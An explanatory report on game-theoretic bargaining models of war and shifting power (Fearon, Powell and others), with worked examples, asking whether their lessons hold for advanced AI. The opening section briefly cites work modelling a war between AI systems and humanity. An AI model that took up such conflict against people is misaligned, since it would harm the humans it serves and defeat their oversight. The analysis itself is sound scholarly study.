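# Why small shifts of power are said to allow peaceful renegotiation, and whether the assumptions hold for advanced AI

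## The puzzle of costly war and the ideas the models use

The bargaining model of war treats armed conflict as a failed negotiation. Two states dispute something of value, such as territory or influence. They can agree to divide it or fight over it, and fighting destroys part of it. From 1995 onwards, the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell used such models to study rivals whose relative strength is changing. They showed that if power shifts far enough in a single round of bargaining, the rivals may fight even when both understand the situation perfectly and both would do better at peace. If power shifts only a little at a time, the side gaining strength can ask for slightly better terms each round, the other side can grant them, and neither gains by fighting. People therefore often infer that gradual change lets rivals renegotiate peacefully.

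Writers on advanced AI use this reasoning because AI may shift power between states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the first country to build artificial superintelligence (ASI, AI far beyond human ability) may gain such a decisive advantage that no treaty could restrain it, which gives its rivals a reason to attack before then. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the same model to a war between AI systems and humanity, and proposes capping increases in AI capabilities. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that an AI takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. By this reasoning, steady AI progress would keep each shift of power small enough for rivals to bargain over.

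### War as a costly lottery

Wars are costly, and states know this before they start one. Both sides would have been better off agreeing in advance to whatever division the war produces, because they would have kept what the fighting destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that any explanation of war between rational states must therefore show what stopped the two sides from reaching a settlement that both preferred. Showing that a state expected to gain from fighting is not enough.

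In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), and any split that gives each person between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than a fight.

The same scheme applies to states. The rising state, R, is the side whose odds in a war are improving, and the declining state, D, is its rival. The probability that R would win a war fought now is p. This report follows *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) in assuming that war destroys a fraction d of the benefits in dispute (the cost share) and that the winner takes whatever survives.

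Suppose that p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, so R has a 30% chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy a fifth of the total value. Fighting is then worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the total to R and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to D. These war values are what each state can expect if it fights now, and so the least it will accept in peace. R will accept any share above 0.24, and D will accept any R share below 0.44, since that leaves D more than 0.56. The bargaining range is therefore the set of R shares between 0.24 and 0.44.

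The range is 0.2 wide, exactly the fraction that the war would have destroyed. In general it runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d, so a change in p moves the range without narrowing it:

| p | R's war value | D's war value | R shares that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.24 to 0.44 |
| 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.64 to 0.84 |
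| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 to 1.00 |

Even a state that is certain to lose a war may keep something, because its opponent would rather concede a little than bear the costs of war. Slantchev (2014) makes this point in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* and adds that at most one state can prefer war to the existing division, since the two war values add up to less than the whole. Suppose that R holds only 0.10 when p = 0.3. R would rather fight than accept this share. But D can avoid war by moving the border to give R 0.24. D then keeps 0.76, more than the 0.56 it could expect from fighting.

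Fearon listed three assumptions behind the range: there is some true probability that R would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently; neither state likes gambling for its own sake; and the parties can divide the thing in dispute finely enough. He thought indivisibility was seldom a real obstacle, since states can add side payments or link one issue to another. Powell went further, arguing that two states disputing something indivisible can draw lots for it with the same odds that a war would give them and avoid the damage of fighting. Drawing lots also works for states that enjoy risk. The loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize, but that is a problem of enforcement rather than divisibility.

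A bargaining range therefore exists under very broad conditions, and war still needs an explanation. Private information about strength or resolve can cause states to miss the range. Shifting power can too, even when both sides know exactly where the range lies.

### Rounds, discounting and solving a game backwards

Power shifts over time, so models of shifting power have the two states divide a stream of benefits, one unit in each round, instead of a single prize. A round is how long one division holds before either side can reopen it. The models don't specify its length, which could be a month or a decade.

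States give later benefits less weight than present ones. The discount factor, δ, is the weight of the next round's benefits relative to this round's. With δ = 0.9, a unit due next round counts for 0.9 today, and a unit due the round after counts for 0.81. An endless stream of one unit per round is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 10. A war fought now at p = 0.3 destroys a fifth of that stream, leaving expected values of 2.4 for R and 5.6 for D, ten times the earlier war values.

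Economists often call a δ near 1 "patience", but δ also depends on the length of a round. At a yearly discount rate (ρ) of 5 per cent, δ is about 0.95 for a one-year round and about 0.996 for a one-month round. The per-round shift in power (Δ) also depends on the length of a round, while the speed of the shift (v) does not. If p rises by 0.12 a year, v is 0.12, and Δ is 0.12 with yearly rounds and 0.01 with monthly ones.

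The cost of war also takes two forms in the models. Powell treats it as a fixed share of the stream of benefits, however much the states value the future. Fearon instead subtracts a one-off cost, C, measured here in units of one round's benefits. At δ = 0.9 the stream is worth 10, so a C of 2, counting both sides' losses together, equals a cost share of 0.2. At δ = 0.99 the stream is worth 100, and the same C equals a share of only 0.02.

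Game theorists solve these models by working backward from the last decision. In a single round, R makes a demand and D either accepts it or fights. D accepts any demand that leaves it at least 0.56, so R asks for 0.44. (At exactly 0.56 D is indifferent, and in equilibrium it accepts.) D might threaten to fight unless R settles for 0.30, but once R has asked for 0.44, D would gain nothing by fighting, so R ignores the threat. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a pair of plans in which, from every point the game could reach, each side's plan is its best reply to the other's. This rules out empty threats and empty promises. If D makes the offer instead, it offers 0.24 and R accepts, so whoever proposes gets the whole saving from peace.

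An endless game has no last round to start from, but if p stops changing at some point, one can solve the game from that point on and then work back through the earlier rounds.

### The commitment problem

A preventive war is one that a declining side (D) starts now to avoid bargaining from weakness later. Older accounts often treated the expected decline as a sufficient explanation for such a war. Fearon objected that the rising side (R) does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has every reason to offer D concessions, now and later, that would make an attack pointless. An explanation of preventive war must therefore also show why R does not prevent it with such concessions.

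In the running example, p jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 in the next round and stays there, with δ = 0.9 and R making the offers. A permanent deal that gave R 0.34 of every round would be worth 3.4 to R and 6.6 to D, while war now would give them 2.4 and 5.6, so both prefer the deal. But once p has reached 0.8, D will accept anything above 0.16, so R will demand 0.84. R can promise today to keep taking only 0.34, but nobody can make it keep that promise, and D knows this.

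This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. R can still give D the whole of the first round, worth 1, but from the next round on D can count only on its new war value of 1.6, which is worth 1.44 today. The total of 2.44 is far below the 5.6 that D expects from fighting at once. D would fight even if it made all the offers itself, since its best peaceful outcome would then be worth only 4.24. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* describes the obstacle as a kind of liquidity constraint. R will have much more bargaining power later but cannot use it to compensate D now, so anything that lets R give D more up front, such as access to credit or outside aid, eases the problem.

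This holds even if D does not expect an attack. After the jump, R would still rather settle than fight, but D fears the settlement, which leaves it with 0.16. Fearon gives the Gulf War of 1991 as an example. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of Gulf oil would have given it great leverage over an economy that needed the oil. His other example is from 1914. Russia might have liked to promise Germany and Austria, which feared its growing army, that it would show restraint in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have pressed its claims anyway, and Austria would have had to give way. Fearon claims only that this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

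D also has a commitment problem. If D could commit to fighting in the second round rather than accepting R's larger demand, R would gain no leverage from its new strength, and D would have no reason to attack in the first round. But in the second round, war would give D no more than the 0.16 it can get in peace, so its threat to fight is not credible.

Now suppose p makes the same rise from 0.3 to 0.8 in ten steps of 0.05. If D waits one round, its war value falls from 5.6 to 5.2, which is worth 4.68 today, so D loses 0.92 by waiting. R can make up that loss by giving D 0.92 of the first round's benefits and keeping 0.08. The transfer needed falls to 0.88 in the next round and keeps falling as R grows stronger. R keeps 0.44 in the tenth round and 0.84 per round once its rise is over. Neither side would do better by fighting in any round.

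D still ends up with 0.16, as it would have after the sudden jump. But small steps keep D's loss in each round small enough for R to compensate D immediately, so neither side has to rely on a promise about later rounds.

An outside enforcer would remove the difficulty for shifts of any size. *Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative essay on bargaining between powerful AI systems, suggests that such systems might one day be the enforcer that rival states have lacked. It also concedes that faster change worsens commitment problems in the meantime, while higher stakes add to the pressure to negotiate.

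### What the peaceful result assumes

The ten-step peace depends on more than the size of the steps. Several features of the example are simplifications, and the models differ in which of them they keep:

- The discount rate. With δ = 0.9 the later rounds of a long decline count for little. States that care more about the distant future give more weight to everything that D will lose over the whole of R's rise.
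- The length of a round. The example counts steps per round and says nothing about years. Shorter rounds make each step smaller, but they also leave R less to hand over before the next one.
- Who makes the offers. R made them above, and so collected all that peace saved. A different rule divides the savings differently and changes what D can expect from waiting.
- Complete information. Both states knew p, the cost of war and the timetable of the shift, and neither could do anything about that timetable. Powell himself doubts the last part: a state that sees its position slipping can usually move resources into arms, which should make very large shifts rarer than the model allows.
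- Costless bargaining and costless peace. Reopening the terms ten times cost nothing, and neither did the forces that deterred an attack in between. Slantchev notes that if each side must pay to maintain the balance of power, the bargaining range may not exist at all.

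## Fearon's models of 1995 and 1996

Fearon built the simplest model in which shifting power alone causes a war. R makes every demand, and D can only accept it or fight. R would win a war with probability p₁ in the first round and with a higher probability, p₂, in the second round and ever after. Both states know this from the start. The winner of a war takes all the benefits from then on, and fighting costs D a one-off amount C. (C stands for D's own loss throughout this section. R would lose something too, but that has no bearing on D's choice so long as R makes the demands.)

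### The condition for war

Begin with the second round, when p has stopped changing. If D fights, it has a 1 − p₂ chance of winning a stream worth 1/(1 − δ), and it pays C:

D's war value from round two = (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − C

R has no reason to leave D more than this, so it demands p₂ + C(1 − δ) in every round. D accepts because it would get no more by fighting.

Now go back to the first round. The most that R can give D is everything, worth 1. From the next round on, D gets only its new war value, discounted by one round. D's best peaceful prospect is therefore

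1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − C]

while fighting at once is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − C. D fights if that is the larger amount. Multiplying both amounts by 1 − δ and cancelling what they share leaves the condition that Fearon printed:

δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)²

Its meaning is clearer in another form. With Δ for the jump, p₂ − p₁, the same condition reads

δΔ/(1 − δ) > p₁ + C(1 − δ)

The left side is what D loses by waiting, a share Δ of every round from the second onwards. The right side is what D gains. D receives the whole of the first round instead of the 1 − p₁ that a war would have won it on average, a gain of p₁. It also delays the cost of war by one round, which is worth C(1 − δ). D never avoids that cost entirely, because R later demands exactly as much extra as D saves by not fighting.

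Suppose that p₁ = 0.3 and C = 4. For a round of fixed length, the smallest jump that causes war depends on δ as follows:

| δ | Value of the whole stream | D's gain from waiting | D's loss from waiting | Smallest jump that causes war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.70 | 9 × Δ | 0.078 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.50 | 19 × Δ | 0.026 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.34 | 99 × Δ | 0.003 |

At δ = 0.8 the formula gives 0.275, but this figure is meaningless because D would give up everything rather than fight, however large the jump. The whole stream would be worth only 5, so D's 70 per cent chance of winning it would be worth 3.5, less than the war's cost of 4. The formula holds only while p₂ + C(1 − δ) is at most 1, since R cannot demand more than there is.

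These thresholds make it hard to say what counts as a small shift. In the previous section's ten-step example, R's chances rose by 0.05 a round. A single jump of that size is peaceful here at δ = 0.90 but causes war at δ = 0.95.

The thresholds also depend heavily on who makes the offers. Suppose D makes them, as in Powell's restatement of the model, and R's cost of war is also 4. D then keeps everything above R's war value from the second round on, so peace is worth far more to D. The smallest jump that causes war rises from 0.026 to about 0.43 at δ = 0.95, and from 0.003 to about 0.08 at δ = 0.99.

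### Why patience makes war more likely

This conflicts with a familiar lesson about cooperation. When two players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other later for cheating now, so the more they care about the future, the less they gain by cheating. Robert Axelrod's work on tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move, made the idea popular among scholars of international politics, who speak of a long "shadow of the future".

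In Fearon's model, D stands to lose future benefits when power shifts to R. As δ rises, D values those benefits more, but R can still offer only one round's benefits before the jump, and a war still reduces D's payoff by 4. A patient D therefore compares a one-time transfer with a permanent loss.

D also cannot punish R for asking for more, because its only means of punishment is war, and by the second round it has become worse at war. Fearon makes a related point with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, tit-for-tat cannot keep the peace, because the one who is shot dead cannot retaliate. That example concerns the advantage of striking first, but a decisive war creates a similar obstacle by leaving no later rounds in which the loser could retaliate.

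As δ approaches 1, the smallest jump that causes war approaches zero. If D makes the offers, this threshold falls more slowly but still approaches zero. It stays above zero only if D makes the offers and war also destroys a fixed share of the benefits, as in Powell's version. The prediction about patience can be tested experimentally, and Tingley (2011) later drew on Fearon's model for a laboratory study.

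### Germany in 1914, and giving strength away

In Fearon's example of 1914, Russia is R, and Germany and Austria are D. A Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been a promise about the second round. Fearon thinks it would have been so plainly unenforceable that there was no point in proposing it. Germany and Austria would also have had trouble monitoring it.

Misjudgement also played a part. At the start of the July crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would give way over Serbia. They discounted Russian warnings because they knew that Russia had reason to bluff, and on 18 July the German secretary of state told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon thought later research should examine how such misjudgements combine with the fear of decline. The model also fits loosely because German leaders feared that the Russian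 army would keep growing for years, while the model has one jump in power after a single round.

In the model, R may also avoid war and gain by giving away some of the sources of its coming strength, if it can do so reliably. Suppose that δ = 0.95, that war costs each side 4, and that R, which makes the demands, expects its chance of winning to rise from 0.3 to 0.5. D will attack, and the war is worth 2 to R (0.3 × 20, less 4). If R instead gives up enough ships or territory to stop at 0.32, D no longer gains by attacking. D settles for its war value of 10, and R gets the other 10.

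Fearon sees this logic in the European practice of "compensation", by which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proved the idea formally. In his model, two states bargain in two rounds, and every offer divides both the territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war. No equilibrium of this model includes a war, however large the expected shift. He concludes that shifting power leads to war only when something makes bargaining over power impossible or too costly.

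Fearon gives several cases in which states did bargain over a shift in power. After the First World War, the United States was building a navy that would overtake Britain's. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the fleets of five powers, and complying with it meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1769, Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria. Austria then received part of Poland in the partition of 1772, which restored the balance at Poland's expense.

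Chadefaux also lists reasons why the remedy can fail. A state cannot hand over its morale, its training or what it has learned, though he thinks this matters less than it seems because R can compensate with larger cuts to its material forces. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, do not come in small units. An asset may also bring both wealth and power, so a state that gives up the power loses the wealth too. China, he suggests, might be unwilling to slow its economy merely to reassure its neighbours. The proof therefore covers only the power that R can give up in the right amount, with an acceptable loss, and without being able to take it back.

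### Concessions that strengthen the receiver

In the 1995 model, D's concessions don't affect R's rise. But ceding territory can strengthen the state that receives it, because the territory may provide resources or a good defensive position. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns did not trust him to stop there, and that this distrust may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. One might expect the same fear to make most bargaining over territory fail, since each concession makes the next demand harder to resist.

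Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, showed that it usually does not. The paper is a conference draft dated October 1996 and was still unpublished when Powell summarised it ten years later.

The two states divide a territory of size 1. R holds a share x, and its chance of winning a war, p(x), rises with x from 0 when it holds nothing to 1 when it holds everything. In each round R demands a new share, and D either gives way or fights. If D fights at once, R has only the strength its old share provides, because it has had no time to use the new land. If D gives way, R enters the next round stronger.

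Write xₜ₋₁ for R's old share and xₜ for its new demand. In equilibrium, if land is worth the same to D however much it holds, R's demand solves

(1 − p(xₜ₋₁))/(1 − δ) − C = (1 − xₜ) + δ[(1 − p(xₜ))/(1 − δ) − C]

The left side is what D would get by fighting now. The right side is what D gets by giving way, which is the land it still holds this round plus the discounted value of being able to fight next round with worse odds. D can't count on more than that, because R's next demand will again leave it exactly as well off as a war would. Each solution is the starting point for the next demand, so solving the equation repeatedly gives the whole sequence of demands.

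The simplest case is p(x) = x, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. The equation then reduces to

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + C(1 − δ)²

R takes a slice of the same size in each round. With C = 4 and δ = 0.95 the slice is 0.01, and from a starting share of 0.30 the first rounds go like this:

| Round | R's share before | R's demand | D's value if it fights | D's value if it gives way |
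|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 10.0 | 0.69 + 0.95 × 9.8 = 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 9.8 | 0.68 + 0.95 × 9.6 = 9.8 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 9.6 | 0.67 + 0.95 × 9.4 = 9.6 |

R always demands the most that D will accept without fighting. A smaller demand would leave D with land that R could have taken peacefully, and D would fight if R demanded more. R never wants a war, because it gains everything that the two sides save by avoiding one. The territory is worth 20 over the whole future. At the start, D's prospects are worth 10, so R's are worth the other 10, while a war would bring R 6 minus its own costs.

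If p(x) has no jumps, a smaller demand adds less to R's strength, and R can always find one small enough that D prefers accepting it to war. In the 1996 model, R sets the pace of its own rise and takes small steps because larger ones would start a war. In the 1995 model, the size of the shift is given, so R cannot choose to rise more slowly.

D still resists more because it cares about the future. If the land had no effect on power and p stayed at 0.3, R could demand 0.50 in the first round and keep it. Because the land does affect power, R needs twenty rounds to reach 0.50. At δ = 0.99 the slices shrink to 0.0004.

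The peace is bad for D. After fifty rounds R holds 0.80, D would lose as much by fighting a war as it could hope to win, and R can demand the rest. D would rather "go out of business" quietly, as Fearon puts it, than fight. He calls the process salami tactics, a term associated with the strategist Thomas Schelling. If each slice is thin enough, D can never credibly threaten war over the next one.

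Whether the process ends in elimination depends on how strongly land affects the odds. Suppose p(x) is a straight line through the point where equal shares give equal chances. If the line is flatter than p(x) = x, a small state can still defend itself fairly well, and the demands lead to a stable division. With a slope of 0.5, C = 4 and δ = 0.99, R ends up with 0.58 from almost any starting point. If the line is steeper, small gains produce large advantages, and the outcome depends on where the two sides began. With a slope of 2, R gradually absorbs D if it starts above 0.46. If it starts below that, it has to keep making concessions until it has almost nothing left, even though it makes all the offers.

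### What the peaceful result leaves out

Fearon's proof that war never occurs covers only the case in which one state makes all the offers. He also considers other procedures that let both sides fight in any round, and finds that the slope of p(x) has much the same effect on where the bargaining leads. But this finding assumes that the bargaining stays peaceful and that the border keeps moving in one direction. In one of his examples, both states announce demands at the same time and go to war if the demands are incompatible. With p(x) = x, this procedure can produce peace, elimination or war, depending on what each state expects of the other.

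The proof also assumes that both states have the same discount factor. Chadefaux drops this assumption in a two-round version and finds that war can occur if p(x) is steep enough. The risk arises when D is patient and R is impatient. D needs a large share now to keep its strength for later. A patient R could concede that share, since its growing power would make up for the loss in the next round. An R that cares little about the next round will not concede it, and D fights. Chadefaux admits that nobody can observe discount rates directly, so it is hard to say which real pairs of states are in this position.

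In many bargaining models, a round is just the time it takes to answer an offer, and theorists often study what happens as that time becomes very short. Fearon warns against doing this in his model, because a round must also be long enough for a state to turn new territory into military strength.

### Where power jumps

War returns if p(x) has a jump. Suppose the border lies on a river, each state holds half the land, and R has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war because it uses its resources better. Once R has a foothold on the far bank, its chance rises to 70 per cent. Suppose also that δ = 0.99 and a war costs each side 4.

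R is not content with a border at the river, because half the land for ever is worth 50 to it and a war is worth 56 (0.6 × 100, less 4). D could offer a strip on the far bank, but R would then hold the crossing and use it to demand more. Even the thinnest strip would leave D with prospects worth about 26, while fighting at once is worth 36. A permanent border at 0.60 would give R 60 and D 40, which is better for both than war, but R cannot promise to stop there, so they fight. With these numbers, a rise of only 0.002 in R's chances of winning would be enough to cause the war.

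In Fearon's model, a jump causes war only if one side would rather fight than accept the existing division, which happens when power is moderately out of balance. If R's chance of winning at the river were 50 per cent, a war would be worth 46 to it, so it would prefer to keep its half, and the border would stay at the river. When the imbalance is extreme, the weaker state's small share is about as much as it could expect from a war.

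The same thing happens if the land comes in indivisible pieces. Giving up one piece then changes the odds by a fixed amount, and if D is patient enough, it will fight over even the smallest piece. Fortifications and strategic heights such as the Golan could also produce jumps in the odds. Fearon credits the political scientist Harrison Wagner with suggesting that the way leaders think could have the same effect. Even if the true odds change smoothly, a government may believe that it has a chance with what it now holds but would be crushed if it conceded any more.

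Researchers disagree about how much small jumps matter. Powell points out that rivers and mountains are everywhere, so the practical consequences would be large if any jump could cause war. He finds that whether a small jump can do so depends on which state makes the offers. If the dissatisfied state makes them, any jump can still lead to war between patient states. If the other state makes them and war destroys a share d of the benefits, war requires a jump larger than d/(1 − d), or 0.25 when d = 0.2. The state making the offers keeps the benefits that war would have destroyed, so it can give up more before war becomes the better choice.

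## Powell's models from 1999 to 2006

The claim that small steps are safe comes mainly from Powell's work. In Fearon's 1995 model, power jumps once, and between patient states even a tiny jump can start a war. In Powell's book *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), power rises in many equal steps, and war is certain if a single step is larger than roughly the share of the benefits that a war would destroy. Powell later generalized this result into a condition for costly conflict. People find gradual change reassuring largely because small steps fall far short of that condition.

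### A rise in many steps

Powell (2004) restates the 1999 model in a simple form in *The Inefficient Use of Power*. Two states, D and R, share a territory. In each round D either attacks or proposes a new border, and R can accept the proposal, refuse it or attack. If R accepts, the new border takes effect at once. If R refuses, the old border stands for that round and D begins the next. R's chance of winning a war, p, rises by Δ in each of T rounds and then stops rising. Both states know this timetable.

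A war ends the game and gives the winner all the territory. Whoever wins, each side also loses a fixed share of the benefits of every round from then on. D and R each have their own share, and the two shares together correspond to d in the running example.

Suppose that D is deciding whether to fight while p is still rising. War now is worth

(1 − p − D's cost share)/(1 − δ)

If D waits, it can get at most the whole of this round, worth 1. From the next round on, R can fight with a chance of p + Δ, so it will never settle for less than that war would bring. D can hope for no more than the rest. Its best peaceful prospect is therefore

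1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ − R's cost share)]/(1 − δ)

D is sure to fight if war is worth more than this. Multiplying both amounts by 1 − δ and cancelling what they share gives

δΔ > (1 − δ)p + D's cost share + δ × R's cost share

As in Fearon's condition, the left side is what D loses by waiting and the right side is the most it can gain. Here D avoids all its own losses from war, and from the next round on it also keeps what R saves by not fighting, because D makes the offers.

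Suppose that p = 0.3 and that war costs each side a tenth of the benefits. War is then certain if the step exceeds 0.30 at δ = 0.8, 0.22 at δ = 0.95 or 0.20 at δ = 0.99. For very patient states, the threshold is the sum of the two cost shares.

T does not appear in the condition. At δ = 0.95, a rise from 0.3 to 0.8 in one step easily meets the condition, but the same rise in ten steps of 0.05 falls far short. The condition does not become easier to meet as the rise continues, because the term (1 − δ)p grows with p. If the first step is too small, later steps of the same size are too small as well.

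The formula slightly overstates how large a step in p must be to cause war, because R already holds some territory and D cannot take it back without a fight. Suppose R holds a quarter of the territory and is content with this for now, and p will rise only once. D then keeps three quarters of this round's benefits instead of all, and at δ = 0.95 war breaks out if the step exceeds 0.21 instead of 0.22. This difference vanishes as δ approaches 1.

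In 1999 Powell judged that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause war in this way. A rough calculation supports him. If two economies start out equal, R's grows by 10 per cent a year and D's by 3 per cent, and p equals R's share of their combined output, then p rises by about 0.016 in the first year. With one-year rounds, δ = 0.95 and the same costs of war, the rise would have to exceed 0.23 to cause war. Even if war cost nothing, a rise of 0.016 would be too small, because D would gain more from getting all of this year's benefits (0.025 on the formula's scale) than from avoiding one year's decline (0.016).

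Powell also warned that it is extremely hard to find plausible values for such a simple model. Nobody knows how long a round lasts or how closely p follows output. His judgement covers only growth, and a new weapon or a change of alliance could change p much faster.

### A condition for any order of offers

In 2004 Powell generalised the argument. Take any course of events in which the two states never fight. R gets at least nothing in this round, and in the next round it can always fall back on war. Its prospects are therefore worth at least its next war value, discounted by one round. D can have at most everything else. If D's war value now is more than that, D will fight, so war is unavoidable whenever

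D's war value now + δ × R's war value next round > everything there is to divide

This is the one-round condition. In the running example, p jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 with d = 0.2 and δ = 0.9. D's war value now is 5.6. R's war value after the jump will be 6.4, worth 5.76 today. The two claims total 11.36, but there is only 10 to divide. If p instead rises to 0.35 in the next round, R's claim is worth only 2.52 today, and the total of 8.12 is well below 10, which leaves room for a settlement.

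Subtracting both states' present war values from each side puts the condition in another form:

δ × R's war value next round − R's war value now > what the two states save by not fighting

In the example, the jump adds 3.36 to R's war value, more than the 2 that peace saves, while the small step adds only 0.12. People usually mean this version when they say that large, rapid shifts of power cause war.

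The argument depends only on the total to be divided and on what each state can secure by fighting, whatever the other does. The result is therefore the same whoever proposes terms, and whether the two states take turns making offers, announce demands at the same moment or haggle for a hundred exchanges within one round. No procedure can satisfy claims that add up to more than the whole. More elaborate strategies do not help either, because a state can always answer a threatened punishment by going to war. In a later handbook chapter, Powell notes that any bargaining procedure will do, so long as each side has a chance to fight at some point in the round.

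The shift does not have to follow a fixed timetable. If R's future strength is random, the condition can use R's expected war value. A small chance of a very large shift then has about the same effect as a small shift that is certain.

In a repeated game, by contrast, the players face the same situation every round, so their war values never change. R's discounted war value next round can't exceed its war value now, so the condition can never hold. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can then always sustain an outcome that wastes nothing.

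Powell found the same mechanism in several models that have little else in common:

- Coups. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled a poor majority and a rich elite competing for control of a state. In a recession the elite can seize power cheaply. The poor would like to prevent a coup by promising low taxes for years, but the elite knows that they will raise taxes once the economy recovers and the threat has gone.
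- Civil wars. In a model by Fearon, a government is occasionally weak, and regional rebels expect it to recover soon. It would have to concede control of the region for many rounds to satisfy them, and once it is strong again it will take that control back. The rebels fight while they can.
- Rigid laws. Rui de Figueiredo asked why politicians choose policies that are costly to change. A party that seldom wins office may do so because its opponents will probably return soon and overturn anything that they can change easily.

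In each case one side is strong only for the moment, and the other cannot make a believable promise to keep paying it afterwards.

### Why the condition cannot prove peace

The one-round condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. It holds when D would rather fight than accept even the best peaceful outcome imaginable, in which case no bargaining procedure can prevent war. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how much D can expect to get from peace in practice.

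Suppose that p jumps from 0.3 to 0.6, again with d = 0.2 and δ = 0.9. D's war value now is 5.6, and R's war value after the jump is worth 4.32 today. The total is 9.92, just under 10, so the condition does not hold. Whether there is war then depends on who makes the offers. If D does, it keeps the whole of the first round and gives R only its war value after that. This leaves D with 5.68, more than it would get from war, so there is peace. If R makes the offers, D can expect at most 1 from the first round plus its own later war value, worth 2.88 today. The total of 3.88 is less than 5.6, so D attacks.

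Powell checked how much the condition misses by comparing it with the full solution of each model he reviewed, and found little or no gap. The two coincide exactly in Fearon's model of civil war, and they coincide as δ approaches 1 in Powell's own 1999 model. But that last comparison assumes that, from the next round on, D can hold R's payoff down to what R would get by fighting at once. D may be unable to do this if R expects to keep gaining power, since R may prefer to wait even if it gets nothing in the meantime. Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, considers shifts over a longer period and finds that slow but persistent ones can also cause war.

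### War as a lasting loss

In 2006 Powell went back to a single jump in power, with D making the offers and war destroying a share d of all present and future benefits. D is sure to fight if

Δ > [p + d/(1 − d)]/δ − p

With p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the jump must exceed about 0.39 at δ = 0.8, 0.28 at δ = 0.95 and 0.26 at δ = 0.99. As δ approaches 1, the threshold approaches d/(1 − d), which is 0.25. This limit is slightly higher than d because the winner takes only what survives the war, so a jump of 0.25 raises R's war value by 0.20 of the total, the same share that the war would destroy.

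These thresholds are far higher than Fearon's, which fall towards zero as states become more patient. Two differences between the models account for this: the form of the war cost and who makes the offers. The table changes them one at a time, with p = 0.3 throughout, and gives the smallest jump that causes war:

| Who makes the offers | Cost of war | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 | As δ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
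| R | One-off, 4 for each side | 0.026 | 0.003 | 0 |
| R | A fifth of all benefits | 0.029 | 0.006 | 0 |
| D | One-off, 4 for each side | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0 |
| D | A fifth of all benefits | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

If R makes the offers, the form of the war cost hardly matters, because R takes everything that peace saves in later rounds and D gains little from peace beyond what R gives it in the first round. If D makes the offers, it keeps those savings, which can make up for a large loss of power. But if the cost is a one-off, the savings become a smaller share of the whole stream of benefits as δ rises, falling from 40 per cent at δ = 0.95 to 8 per cent at δ = 0.99.

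The safety of moderate steps between patient states therefore depends on both assumptions, as does the limit for jumps at rivers and mountains that Powell derived in an appendix to the 2006 article. Powell thinks it "perhaps more natural" to treat the cost as a share, and in the handbook chapter he says a disadvantage of other versions is that they make war almost free for patient states. A permanent share suits a war that leaves lasting ruin, but it fits less well if the survivors rebuild within a few years, because the loss is then more like Fearon's one-off cost.

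The assumption that D makes the offers is even harder to defend. One state rarely sets the terms of every negotiation, and a state that is gaining strength might be expected to make more of the demands. In the handbook chapter, Powell himself has R make all the offers. War then breaks out whenever D would lose more from one round of decline than R can give it at once, and the margin of 0.25 disappears.

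### The limit on what R can hand over

All these results depend on the assumption that R can give D no more than the present round's benefits, however rich R will be later.

In the running example, when p is about to jump from 0.3 to 0.8 and R makes the offers, R would have to hand over 4.16 in the first round to keep the peace. Only 1 is available, so R falls 3.16 short.

Outside credit, one of the remedies that Powell mentions, could close the gap. If a bank or a friendly government lent R the missing 3.16 at the states' own discount rate, R could repay it from its 0.84 of every round after the jump, which is worth 7.56 today. After repaying the loan, R would still have 4.40, compared with 2.4 from a war. D would get its 5.6, so neither side would fight.

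Foreign aid is simpler than a loan because the donor does not need repayment, but the donor must want peace enough to pay for it. In the example, it would have to give more than three rounds' worth of everything in dispute. A lender must trust R to repay once R has become strong, and may be no better able than D to hold R to its promises. Outside money is more likely to help when the shortfall is small, or when the lender can seize assets or cut off trade that R values.

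In the handbook chapter, the ceiling also varies with the economy. Benefits vary at random from round to round, and a war destroys all of the current round's benefits and a share of all later ones. D's war value therefore does not depend on whether the current round is good or bad, but the amount R can offer D does.

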